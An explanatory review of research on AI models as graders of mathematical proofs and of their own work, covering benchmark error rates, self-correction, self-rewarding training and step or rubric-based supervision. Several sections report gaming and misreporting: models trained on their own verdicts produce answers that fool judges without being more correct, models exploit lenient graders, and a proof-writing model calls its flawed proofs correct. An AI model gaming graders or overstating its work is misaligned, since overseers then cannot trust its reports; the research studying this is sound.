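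In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in July 2026. Experts with doctoral-level training judged 888 AI-written proofs of problems from undergraduate and doctoral courses, examinations and contests. They separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from slips that are easy to fix. The table gives four models' error rates based only on the verdict. The last column applies those rates to a set in which 20% of the proofs are correct.

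| Grader | Correct proofs it rejected | Wrong proofs it accepted | Balanced F1 | Accepted proofs that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 28% |

The paper's headline figure is a best balanced F1 of 65.1, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is lower than it would be for verdicts alone because the model also had to give sound reasons and find the error. Another AI model compared each explanation with the experts' analysis, and human checkers agreed with its comparisons 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs but got credit for only 55.1% once its reasons counted, so in about a quarter of its correct rejections, its explanation did not match the experts' well enough.

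These rates probably overstate how often the models would err on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had varied and removed those that were easy to judge. Some false rejections also came from applying a stricter standard than the experts did. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 proofs that the experts accepted, and 94 of those times it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error.

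The most recent measurement, from 25 November 2026, is in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers a contest where people used AI to prove research-level formulas in number theory. The organisers received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs. They compared expert verdicts on 137 of the proofs with those of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, none of which is its developer's strongest model.

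Experts and models rated each proof as correct, partial or having major issues. The models chose the same rating as the experts 66.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for always choosing the most common rating. False positives made up 7.1% of the models' verdicts, but the false acceptance rate is higher because it excludes verdicts on correct proofs. Since the most common of the three ratings covered 39.4% of the proofs, between 61% and 79% of the proofs fell short of correct, and the models accepted about 9% to 12% of those.

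Sorani and colleagues also gave the models AI-written summaries of each proof and its code, with a list of possible problems. False positives fell to 4.9% of verdicts, but the models rejected more correct proofs, and their agreement with the experts dropped slightly to 63.3%. The experts had read AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex to help check the submissions, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

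These last three studies do not establish that newer models are better graders, though they may well be. The best graders' false acceptance rates were 38% in the February study, 27% in July and around 10% in November. But the studies used different proofs, and graders in the November study could mark a doubtful proof "partial" instead of having to accept or reject it. A fair comparison would have old and new models mark the same proofs.

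### Ten unpublished problems

Models also have to judge their own work when they decide whether a proof is ready to submit. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten problems from its eleven organisers' own research. The organisers had proofs of roughly five pages or less, which they had never posted online and kept encrypted until 13 February 2026. Experts had to read each attempt because a problem might have several valid proofs.

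According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts accepted only two. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from the models' confidence about which proofs to trust. Having a second model check the proofs would have helped only partly, because a grader that accepted 38% of wrong proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did on easier university problems, would be expected to accept about three of the eight wrong ones.

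OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, using a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six were likely correct, including the one for problem 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on 20 February, reduced the count to at least five. The organisers' official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded the company that the proof for problem 2 was wrong. Several of the remaining attempts were still under review.

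OpenAI's trial was not a clean test of what a model can do alone. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT, partly to verify it. Even with this help, OpenAI was too optimistic about one proof. Outside specialists could correct the count within a week because the domain is verifiable.

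The organisers ran a stricter trial in the summer, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution with a gap could pass only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the gap without anyone having to check the repair. The referees judged 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one that passed. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

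Later work has distinguished models' verdicts from experts'. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, Ansatz, in which one AI agent checks other agents' arguments. That agent accepted full solutions to nine problems in each of two First Proof batches, including the one in metric geometry. The researchers say that these results differ from expert validation, and their own later reviews found disagreements. The agent's acceptance of a solution is a reason for experts to review it, but does not yet establish that it is a proof.

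### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking a proof may be easier for a model than producing one, just as checking a sudoku is easier for people than solving it. If so, developers could use a model to supervise others that are better at mathematics than it is.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mark the steps in their own solutions. On most problems, all three models marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers concluded that a grader may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

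Comparing a model's score for writing solutions with its score for checking them favours checking, however. If 60% of a solution's steps are correct, a grader that accepts every step without reading it will be right about 60% of them, which equals the score for writing. Any model that catches a few errors without raising many false alarms will therefore seem better at checking than at writing. Guessing can get about half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but will almost never produce a valid proof, so the two scores do not measure difficulty on the same scale.

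Kong and colleagues asked whether the models that are best at proving are also the best at checking proofs. They compared 11 models on 31 advanced problems, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between proving and overall checking was 0.214. It was 0.784 between proving and rejecting wrong proofs, and −0.492 between proving and accepting correct ones. Stronger provers tended to reject more of the wrong proofs, but also more of the correct ones. Eleven models are a small sample, but the result suggests that a developer cannot assume a good prover will be a good grader.

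Catching errors seems to take much of the same knowledge as writing proofs, probably because proofs have gaps. A reader can check a line of algebra by repeating it. But when an author writes that a difficult claim follows from standard arguments, the reader has to find those arguments to know whether they exist, which is part of the work of writing the proof. The referees for Abouzaid and colleagues often met this problem. The AI systems had spelled out the routine parts in detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps, and some cited papers that did not contain the results they needed. Checking work is much easier than producing it if the author has broken it into small steps, but the advantage shrinks as the gaps get larger.

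The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are newer but less direct evidence. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi argues that the model's checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have emerged. The model also spends much of its effort on verification in its published reasoning. The argument is reasonable, and an unreleased model may be well ahead of any grader in the published tests.

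But there may also be few reported errors because few people have finished reading the papers. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), many of them are over 100 pages long, and mathematicians will probably need years to work through them. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released results for 372, but published no data on the rest. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many wrong proofs the model caught, or how many it would have accepted if nobody had stopped it.

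Models may be especially bad at catching their own mistakes. In the self-marking test by Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own work than in the other models' work. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so those errors may have been harder to spot. All three models most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them at proving. If that pattern holds, graders will have to improve as the models they check get better, just to catch the same share of errors.

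## What goes wrong when a model grades its own work before it is reliable?

A model that grades its own work is likely to approve many of its own mistakes, because whatever led it to a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer. A student who believes that (x + 3)² equals x² + 9 will repeat the mistake if she checks her homework by redoing the same working. She will probably notice a slip, such as writing 8 for 9, because she is unlikely to slip in the same place twice. To discover that her rule is wrong, she needs a check that doesn't use it, such as putting x = 1 into both sides.

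A model that grades its own work before it is reliable may accept wrong answers almost as readily as correct ones, so its approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Asking the same model to check again hardly helps if it misses the same errors each time.

A model can use its own verdicts to revise an answer, choose among several, or provide rewards in training. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) covers all of these uses and warns that rewards may be inaccurate when the same model writes and grades the answers. A bad verdict during revision affects one answer. Choosing is riskier because a model that searches many answers for the one it rates highest is more likely to come across an error it cannot detect. Training can do the most damage because it makes the model produce more of whatever it approved, including on new questions.

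### Revising an answer

Several early papers reported that models reasoned better after criticising their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again given the review. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

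| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

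Some of the earlier papers reported improvements because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model never revised a right answer, so reviewing could not lower its score. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% this way, but anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model to find them. Another improvement came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with set requirements, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before reviewing and 75.1 after.

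Researchers soon disagreed about how general this result was. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites a finding that the models of the time could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases, while *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite side in its title. Newer models reason for much longer before they answer, and thezvi noted that OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model spends much of its reasoning on verification, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to the best current models. The objection to using correct answers still applies, because an experiment can show self-correction only if the model decides for itself whether to change its answer.

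### Choosing among answers

A model can improve its results without outside labels by answering a question several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues found that this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% with nine. When copies of the model criticised one another instead, also with nine answers in total, accuracy reached only 83.0%. Voting works because correct attempts agree while wrong ones often differ, so it cannot fix a mistake that most attempts share.

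Voting is harder to use on proofs and programs because two correct ones rarely match word for word, so the model may have to pick the answer it rates highest. Suppose that 50% of its answers are correct, 45% are wrong in ways it detects, and 5% are misleading, meaning that they are wrong but it rates them above a correct answer. With a single answer, it is right 50% of the time. If it picks from four, it is right 77% of the time, because it can usually discard the obvious failures. If it picks from sixteen, it is right only 44% of the time, because there is a 56% chance that at least one is misleading.

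*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this kind of selection on 120 programming problems. A small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote sixteen programs for each problem and judged them without seeing the tests that decided whether they worked. As the number of programs to choose from rose from one to sixteen, the share of chosen programs that the model approved rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Selection did not make the programs worse, but it made the model far too confident in them.

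### A worked example of training

Suppose the grader sees the same mix of answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones, none of the 45% with noticeable errors, and all of the 5% with hidden errors. After each round, training changes how often the model gives each kind of answer in proportion to how many of that kind the grader accepted.

The grader accepts 45 correct and 5 wrong answers out of the first 100, so the model's answers are 90% correct after one round. That round removes the noticeable errors. Each later round keeps all the hidden errors but only 90% of the correct answers, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers shrinks by a tenth each time. After n rounds, the ratio is 10 × 0.9ⁿ to 1.

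| Rounds of training | Answers that are correct | Answers the grader approves | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 81% |
| 10 | 78% | 92% | 70% |
| 20 | 55% | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | 30% | 97% | 27% |

By round 22 the model is less accurate than it was before training, even though the approval rate has risen in every round. A developer who watched only the approval rate would have no reason to stop after the first round, when the model was most accurate. Testing the grader once, at the start, is not enough, as the last column shows. The grader gave the right verdict on 90% of the original answers, but training then made the errors it misses more common while removing those it could catch.

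The example assumes that the model only ever gives three kinds of answer and that nothing keeps it close to its original behaviour. It also assumes that the grader stays the same, whereas a model that grades itself gets better or worse at grading as it changes.

The pattern of the grader's errors matters more than their number. The decline happens because the grader accepts one kind of wrong answer more reliably than it accepts correct ones. If it accepted a random 10% of all wrong answers each time, its initial error rates would be the same, but the model would be 99% correct after two rounds. This improvement also requires the grader to reject correct answers at random. If it always rejected the same tenth of them, those answers would disappear in the first round and accuracy would stay at 90%.

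Earlier experiments fit this distinction, according to the review in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). One group reported that training can tolerate random grading errors at rates of up to 15%. Another introduced systematic errors and saw anything from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which outcome would occur.

### More convincing answers that are no more correct

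Zhou's main experiment trained models on their own verdicts. In each round, Qwen3-4B answered 128 school word problems four times each and judged its answers without an answer key. Training then made it favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou compared the final answers with a key not used in judging or training.

After two rounds, the share of the model's answers to 1,319 test problems that the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was still wrong. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the approval rate did not become inflated, so the misleading verdicts caused the problem, not the training method.

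These answers also misled judges that were not used in the training. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. Even when Zhou required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to approve an answer, about 65% of the wrong ones still passed, averaged over three runs. Checking answers with a different company's model is therefore less useful than it seems if both models accept the same mistakes.

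Zhou deliberately made the task hard by having the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so this left a lot of room for false approvals. When the model reasoned step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap between the approval rate and accuracy after training was only 9 percentage points. The approval rate became inflated in only three of five runs with a Gemma model. The risk is greatest on problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where people most need a reliable grader.

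### Making the judge answer first

Even when told to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer if it was uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's answer, which the judge could still see. False acceptances fell to 1.2% on the 128 problems tested.

The judge could solve these problems, and wrote the correct answer 97% of the time when it had to commit to one before giving a verdict. Zhou concluded that seeing someone else's answer had biased the judge towards accepting it. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, which was accepted only if it matched the judge's own. The table compares this with ordinary judging. The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates and the model's accuracy of roughly 20%.

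| How the judge worked | Wrong answers it accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer shown, before training | 65% | 28% |
| Judged the answer shown, after training | 91% | 21% |
| Solved the problem without seeing the answer, after training | 1% | 96% |

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. This limit is useful only if the judge is good at the task. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 percentage points to 23. It increased the smallest judge's from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Solving the problem first would not help the student with the wrong rule for (x + 3)² either,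 since she would get x² + 9 again.

Matching also requires a final answer that a program can compare, which a proof may not have. When Zhou used the independent verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

### Training with a lenient grader

Arunkumar and colleagues set out to measure how far a flawed grader's scores depart from the true scores. They used programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can determine exactly which features were responsible for each decision. A model had to explain decisions by naming those features, and its true score fell if it left some out or added irrelevant ones.

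The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps each, using different graders, and recorded the true score throughout. The model started at 0.731 and, with exact grading, reached an average of 0.871 over two runs. In one run with a lenient grader, which checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, the model's grade reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Its explanations included more and more irrelevant features, which this grader did not penalise.

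A grader that checked only whether the model stated the right decision soon gave every attempt full marks. Because good and bad attempts then scored the same, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. A grader that misread 5% of the features at random did little harm, and the model still reached 0.821. One run used an AI model, Claude Haiku, to identify which features an explanation named. It ended at 0.865, about as good as exact grading. In a separate test after the training runs, this grader preferred the worse of two explanations about 9% of the time.

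The researchers repeated the comparison in ten further runs with different software, models and settings. The lenient grader did worse than exact grading in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, much smaller than the 0.22 in the original set-up, and they could not explain the difference.

None of these models graded its own work, so the study is evidence about lenient grading in general. It matters for self-grading because Zhou's models graded their own answers leniently. Giving the judge an answer key does not always prevent the problem either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows a training run in which a small judge was given the correct answer to each school word problem, and the true score of the model it was grading still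 collapsed.

### Correct answers that a model leaves out

A model may write the answer key or tests in advance instead of judging answers one at a time. It can then make the opposite mistake and reject correct work it failed to anticipate. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026), using lists of 15 words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". They asked models either to judge each word separately or to list every word that fits the rule. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and penalized both missing and wrong words. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the listing score from 0.26 to 0.48.

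The models did understand the rules. When the researchers asked three of them to write a short program that tested each word, instead of listing the words, the programs scored at least 0.978. Code was harder, because the models had to work out from a written description what a program should do. The Qwen models' tests rejected at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Most of the faulty tests ran properly but expected the wrong output.

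Reviewing the key did not reliably repair it. The researchers took 240 lists of words with a given meaning, either added two wrong words to each or removed two right ones, and asked models to correct the lists. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the missing ones. The 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% and restored 15%. A reviewer can question a word that is on the list, but has to think of a missing word to notice its absence. The largest model restored 37.5% of the missing words, but it also added more than five unsupported words to each list that had no errors.

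Chen and colleagues also had models write ten lists, combine them, and then judge every word in the result, but this did not consistently beat a single attempt. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the right words, and the models were poor at filtering out their own wrong suggestions. Using an incomplete answer key as a training reward lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on a task with an exact list of right answers and by 18.5 points on the word-meaning task. The second figure is less certain because the dictionary used for scoring also leaves out some valid words.

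These results are for models that answer without reasoning first. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 0.673 to 0.976, almost matching its score for judging. Reasoning helped less consistently with writing tests for code, where Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.650 to 0.864 but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

### When self-grading has helped

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early success in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 conversations written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They then trained it to favour its highest-scoring response over its lowest. GPT-4 rated the model's responses better than GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time after the initial training,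 15.4% after one round of self-grading and 20.4% after two.

This is good evidence that a model can use its own judgements to write more useful responses, though the final judge was also an AI model. The improvement did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues suggested that their method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. The grading also had outside help, since the researchers kept only grading examples whose rankings agreed with people's and used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each stage of training.

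The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that if the judge does not improve along with the model, its feedback stops being useful and the model starts to exploit the judge's errors. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore had the model assess its own judgements as well and trained it on the results. This produced higher agreement with human preferences than ordinary self-rewarding, but agreement peaked in the second round under both methods. With meta-rewarding, it rose from 57.7% after the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. With ordinary self-rewarding, it peaked at 64.1% and ended at 61.5%.

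*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps, which few researchers had studied. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-rewarding can succeed, but its reward is the probability the model assigns to a response, not a written verdict. Training on that reward makes likely responses even more likely, which should help when correct answers are already the more probable ones and reinforce mistakes when wrong answers are.

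There is some evidence of gains in mathematics. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Simonds and colleagues, who reported that models improved by training on rewards they gave themselves, without reference answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that trained repeatedly on answers they had selected as probably correct. By the third round, the smaller model's average score on mathematics tests had risen from 37.1 to 40.3, and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. This training was semi-supervised, meaning some of the problems came with known answers, so the gains do not show how much the models could have improved alone.

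Further rounds brought little improvement or made the scores worse. Yu and colleagues think the likely cause is that errors had built up in the answers the models supplied for themselves. A developer can tell when further rounds have stopped helping only by testing the model on problems whose answers it didn't supply.

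## How can a model be made into a grader that is reliable enough to use?

To make a model into a reliable grader, developers have to train and test it against verdicts it did not produce. People can supply those verdicts by marking single steps or whole proofs. For some tasks, a program with fixed rules can supply them at almost no cost. Some mistakes get past all of these methods, so developers also have to measure how often the finished grader accepts wrong work.

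### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who has to simplify 16/64 might cross out both 6s and write 1/4. The answer is right, but the same method fails on 13/34, where crossing out both 3s also gives 1/4. A teacher who looks only at answers would give full marks for 16/64 and encourage the student to use the method again.

Outcome supervision, which trains a model on whether its final answer is right, has the same weakness. Process supervision trains a model on whether each step is right, so it would penalise the crossing-out. It takes much more work, because somebody has to judge each step, while a program can compare final answers.

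Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often models reach right answers through wrong reasoning. They collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on final answers. Mathematics graduate students then checked the reasoning.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Right final answer | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
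| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public collection | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% |

Only 58 of the 117 right answers came with sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. The faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples and assuming the claim that needed proof. The marking was strict enough that one unjustified step failed a solution, and newer models may well do better. But a reward based on the final answer would have been the same for all 117 solutions.

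### Marking every step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested whether labels on individual steps produce better graders. They used MATH, a collection of high-school mathematics problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions as right, wrong or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K.

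A grader learns little from obvious mistakes, so when choosing solutions for people to label, the researchers favoured those that the current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The grader must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

The trained grader estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Small doubts about each step therefore compound, and a long correct solution can score lower than a shorter one.

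For the main test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the grader picked one per problem. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. This figure does not measure the model's accuracy on a single attempt, and it includes any solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues also trained a grader on final answers alone. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the step-trained grader picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. But the two graders were trained on different solutions, and the answer-trained one was trained on more than ten times as many.

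A fairer comparison used smaller models, all trained on the same solutions. People could not label enough steps for this, so the large step-trained grader supplied the labels. Step labels again gave the best results, whatever the amount of data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the methods on easier school problems.

None of these experiments used the grader as a reward for training the model that wrote the solutions, so they don't show whether the grader would have kept working under such training. The lenient graders in the previous section stopped working when used as rewards.

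### Marking whole proofs

Teachers often mark a long proof by giving points for its main parts. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a test of AI graders built around this kind of marking. It has 435 AI-written solutions to 145 problems from six competitions, and each solution has an expert's score from 0 to 7. More than one expert marked 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

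Each problem has its own marking scheme, a type of rubric (a list of separate criteria for marking work). For a problem about polynomials, the scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for each of the three main steps that follow. It caps the score at 5 if a key lemma has a flaw and gives no points for working through specific examples.

The table shows how far five models' scores were from the experts' on average, depending on what else the models could see.

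| Grader | Problem and proof only | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than a correct solution did, probably because it lists the points for each part of a proof. It also reduced the models' over-scoring. DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 2.6 points too many with no extra material, but only 0.4 too many with the scheme.

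Scores out of 7 are also more useful than right-or-wrong verdicts for choosing among imperfect proofs. Ma and colleagues used their best grader, which combined several runs, to pick one proof out of 16 for each problem. The experts gave these proofs an average score of 4.14. Proofs picked with a simple right-or-wrong grader averaged 2.48, and the best proofs available averaged 4.62.

The grader may agree with the experts partly because both used the same scheme. A model wrote the schemes from known solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. Nobody can write such a scheme for an open problem, because it has no known solution.

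### Labels from models, with human spot checks

Later projects have moved much of the labelling from people to models. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used people mainly to check samples. It started with competition problems and human-written proofs, then had models rephrase the proofs, write new ones, or fill in key steps that the researchers had hidden. The filled-in proofs often contained subtle errors similar to human ones.

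Three models gave five verdicts in total on each proof, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then grouped the proofs by source, writing method and the model that wrote them. People checked samples from each group, and the researchers dropped any group in which the models' verdicts differed too often from the human ones. This left 20,904 labelled proofs after about 100 hours of work, less than a tenth of the time checking them all would have taken.

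These labels are cheaper than expert verdicts but less reliable. The last and largest human sample had to reach only 90% agreement, so a group that passed could have up to about one wrong label in ten. Requiring all five verdicts to agree removes many difficult proofs, but it does not remove errors that all three models missed.

Yang and colleagues tested the resulting graders on proofs that experts had marked individually, including some on which the models had disagreed. Training raised the largest grader's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4%. Two of the models that had supplied the labels, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each scored about 75%. A grader can outperform the models that taught it because their unanimous verdicts are more reliable than any single model's verdicts. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they do not show how many wrong proofs the graders accepted.

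During long training runs, the graders sometimes began producing repetitive or incoherent text. Yang and colleagues suspected that the graders were still being rewarded for reaching the right verdict through careless reasoning. They had another model penalise output that rambled or jumped to a conclusion, which made training more stable. That model did not check the mathematics, so a fluent but false criticism could still earn a reward.

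### Checking the grader's criticisms

Graders sometimes reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, as GPT-5.5 did in the tests described earlier. Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that both writes and grades proofs.

Experts first scored AI-written proofs of olympiad-style problems, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error. The researchers then trained a grader to list a proof's faults and score it. The grader's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the experts' score, so it received a reward of 0.5 if it gave 0 to a proof that the experts had scored 0.5.

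This reward depended only on the score, so the grader could earn all of it while inventing faults. The researchers therefore had experts mark the grader's criticisms on whether the faults were real and justified the score. They used these marks to train a second model, the "meta-verifier", and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average mark for the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But both averages come from the meta-verifier's own marks, so they do not directly show that people would find the criticisms better.

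The grader then supplied rewards for training a model to write proofs. When the researchers asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader could easily find faults. They responded by making honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The grader supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the gap between the model's own score and the grader's, with the result multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the model's comments. The table shows the reward if the meta-verifier gives the comments full marks.

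| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot repair a proof therefore earns more reward by admitting that the proof is wrong. However, the reward treats agreement with the grader as honesty. If the grader misses a mistake, the model earns the full reward for missing it too, and would lose some by pointing it out.

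### Where the human labels stop

As the model wrote better proofs, the grader needed labels for harder ones. Experts labelled these proofs at first, using several AI-written criticisms of each one to help find faults. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling by having the grader read each proof many times.

Repeated reading helps with mistakes that the grader sometimes notices. If it has a 5% chance of spotting a mistake each time, it has a 96% chance of spotting it at least once in 64 readings. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, 96% of correct proofs will receive at least one false complaint. The meta-verifier is meant to remove those complaints, but neither it nor repeated reading helps with a mistake that the grader can never detect.

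In the automatic system, the meta-verifier judged each criticism several times, and the criticism counted only if most judgements supported it. A proof got a low score if enough criticisms counted and full marks if none did. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this system replaced human labelling entirely.

| Stage | Who or what supplied the verdicts |
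|---|---|
| Training the first grader | Experts, who scored proofs |
| Training the meta-verifier | Experts, who marked criticisms |
| Training the model to write proofs | The grader and the meta-verifier |
| Labelling harder proofs at first | Experts, with AI-written criticisms to help them |
| Labelling harder proofs in the last two rounds | The grader and the meta-verifier |
| Marking the final contest proofs | Experts |

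Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, but they give no error rates.

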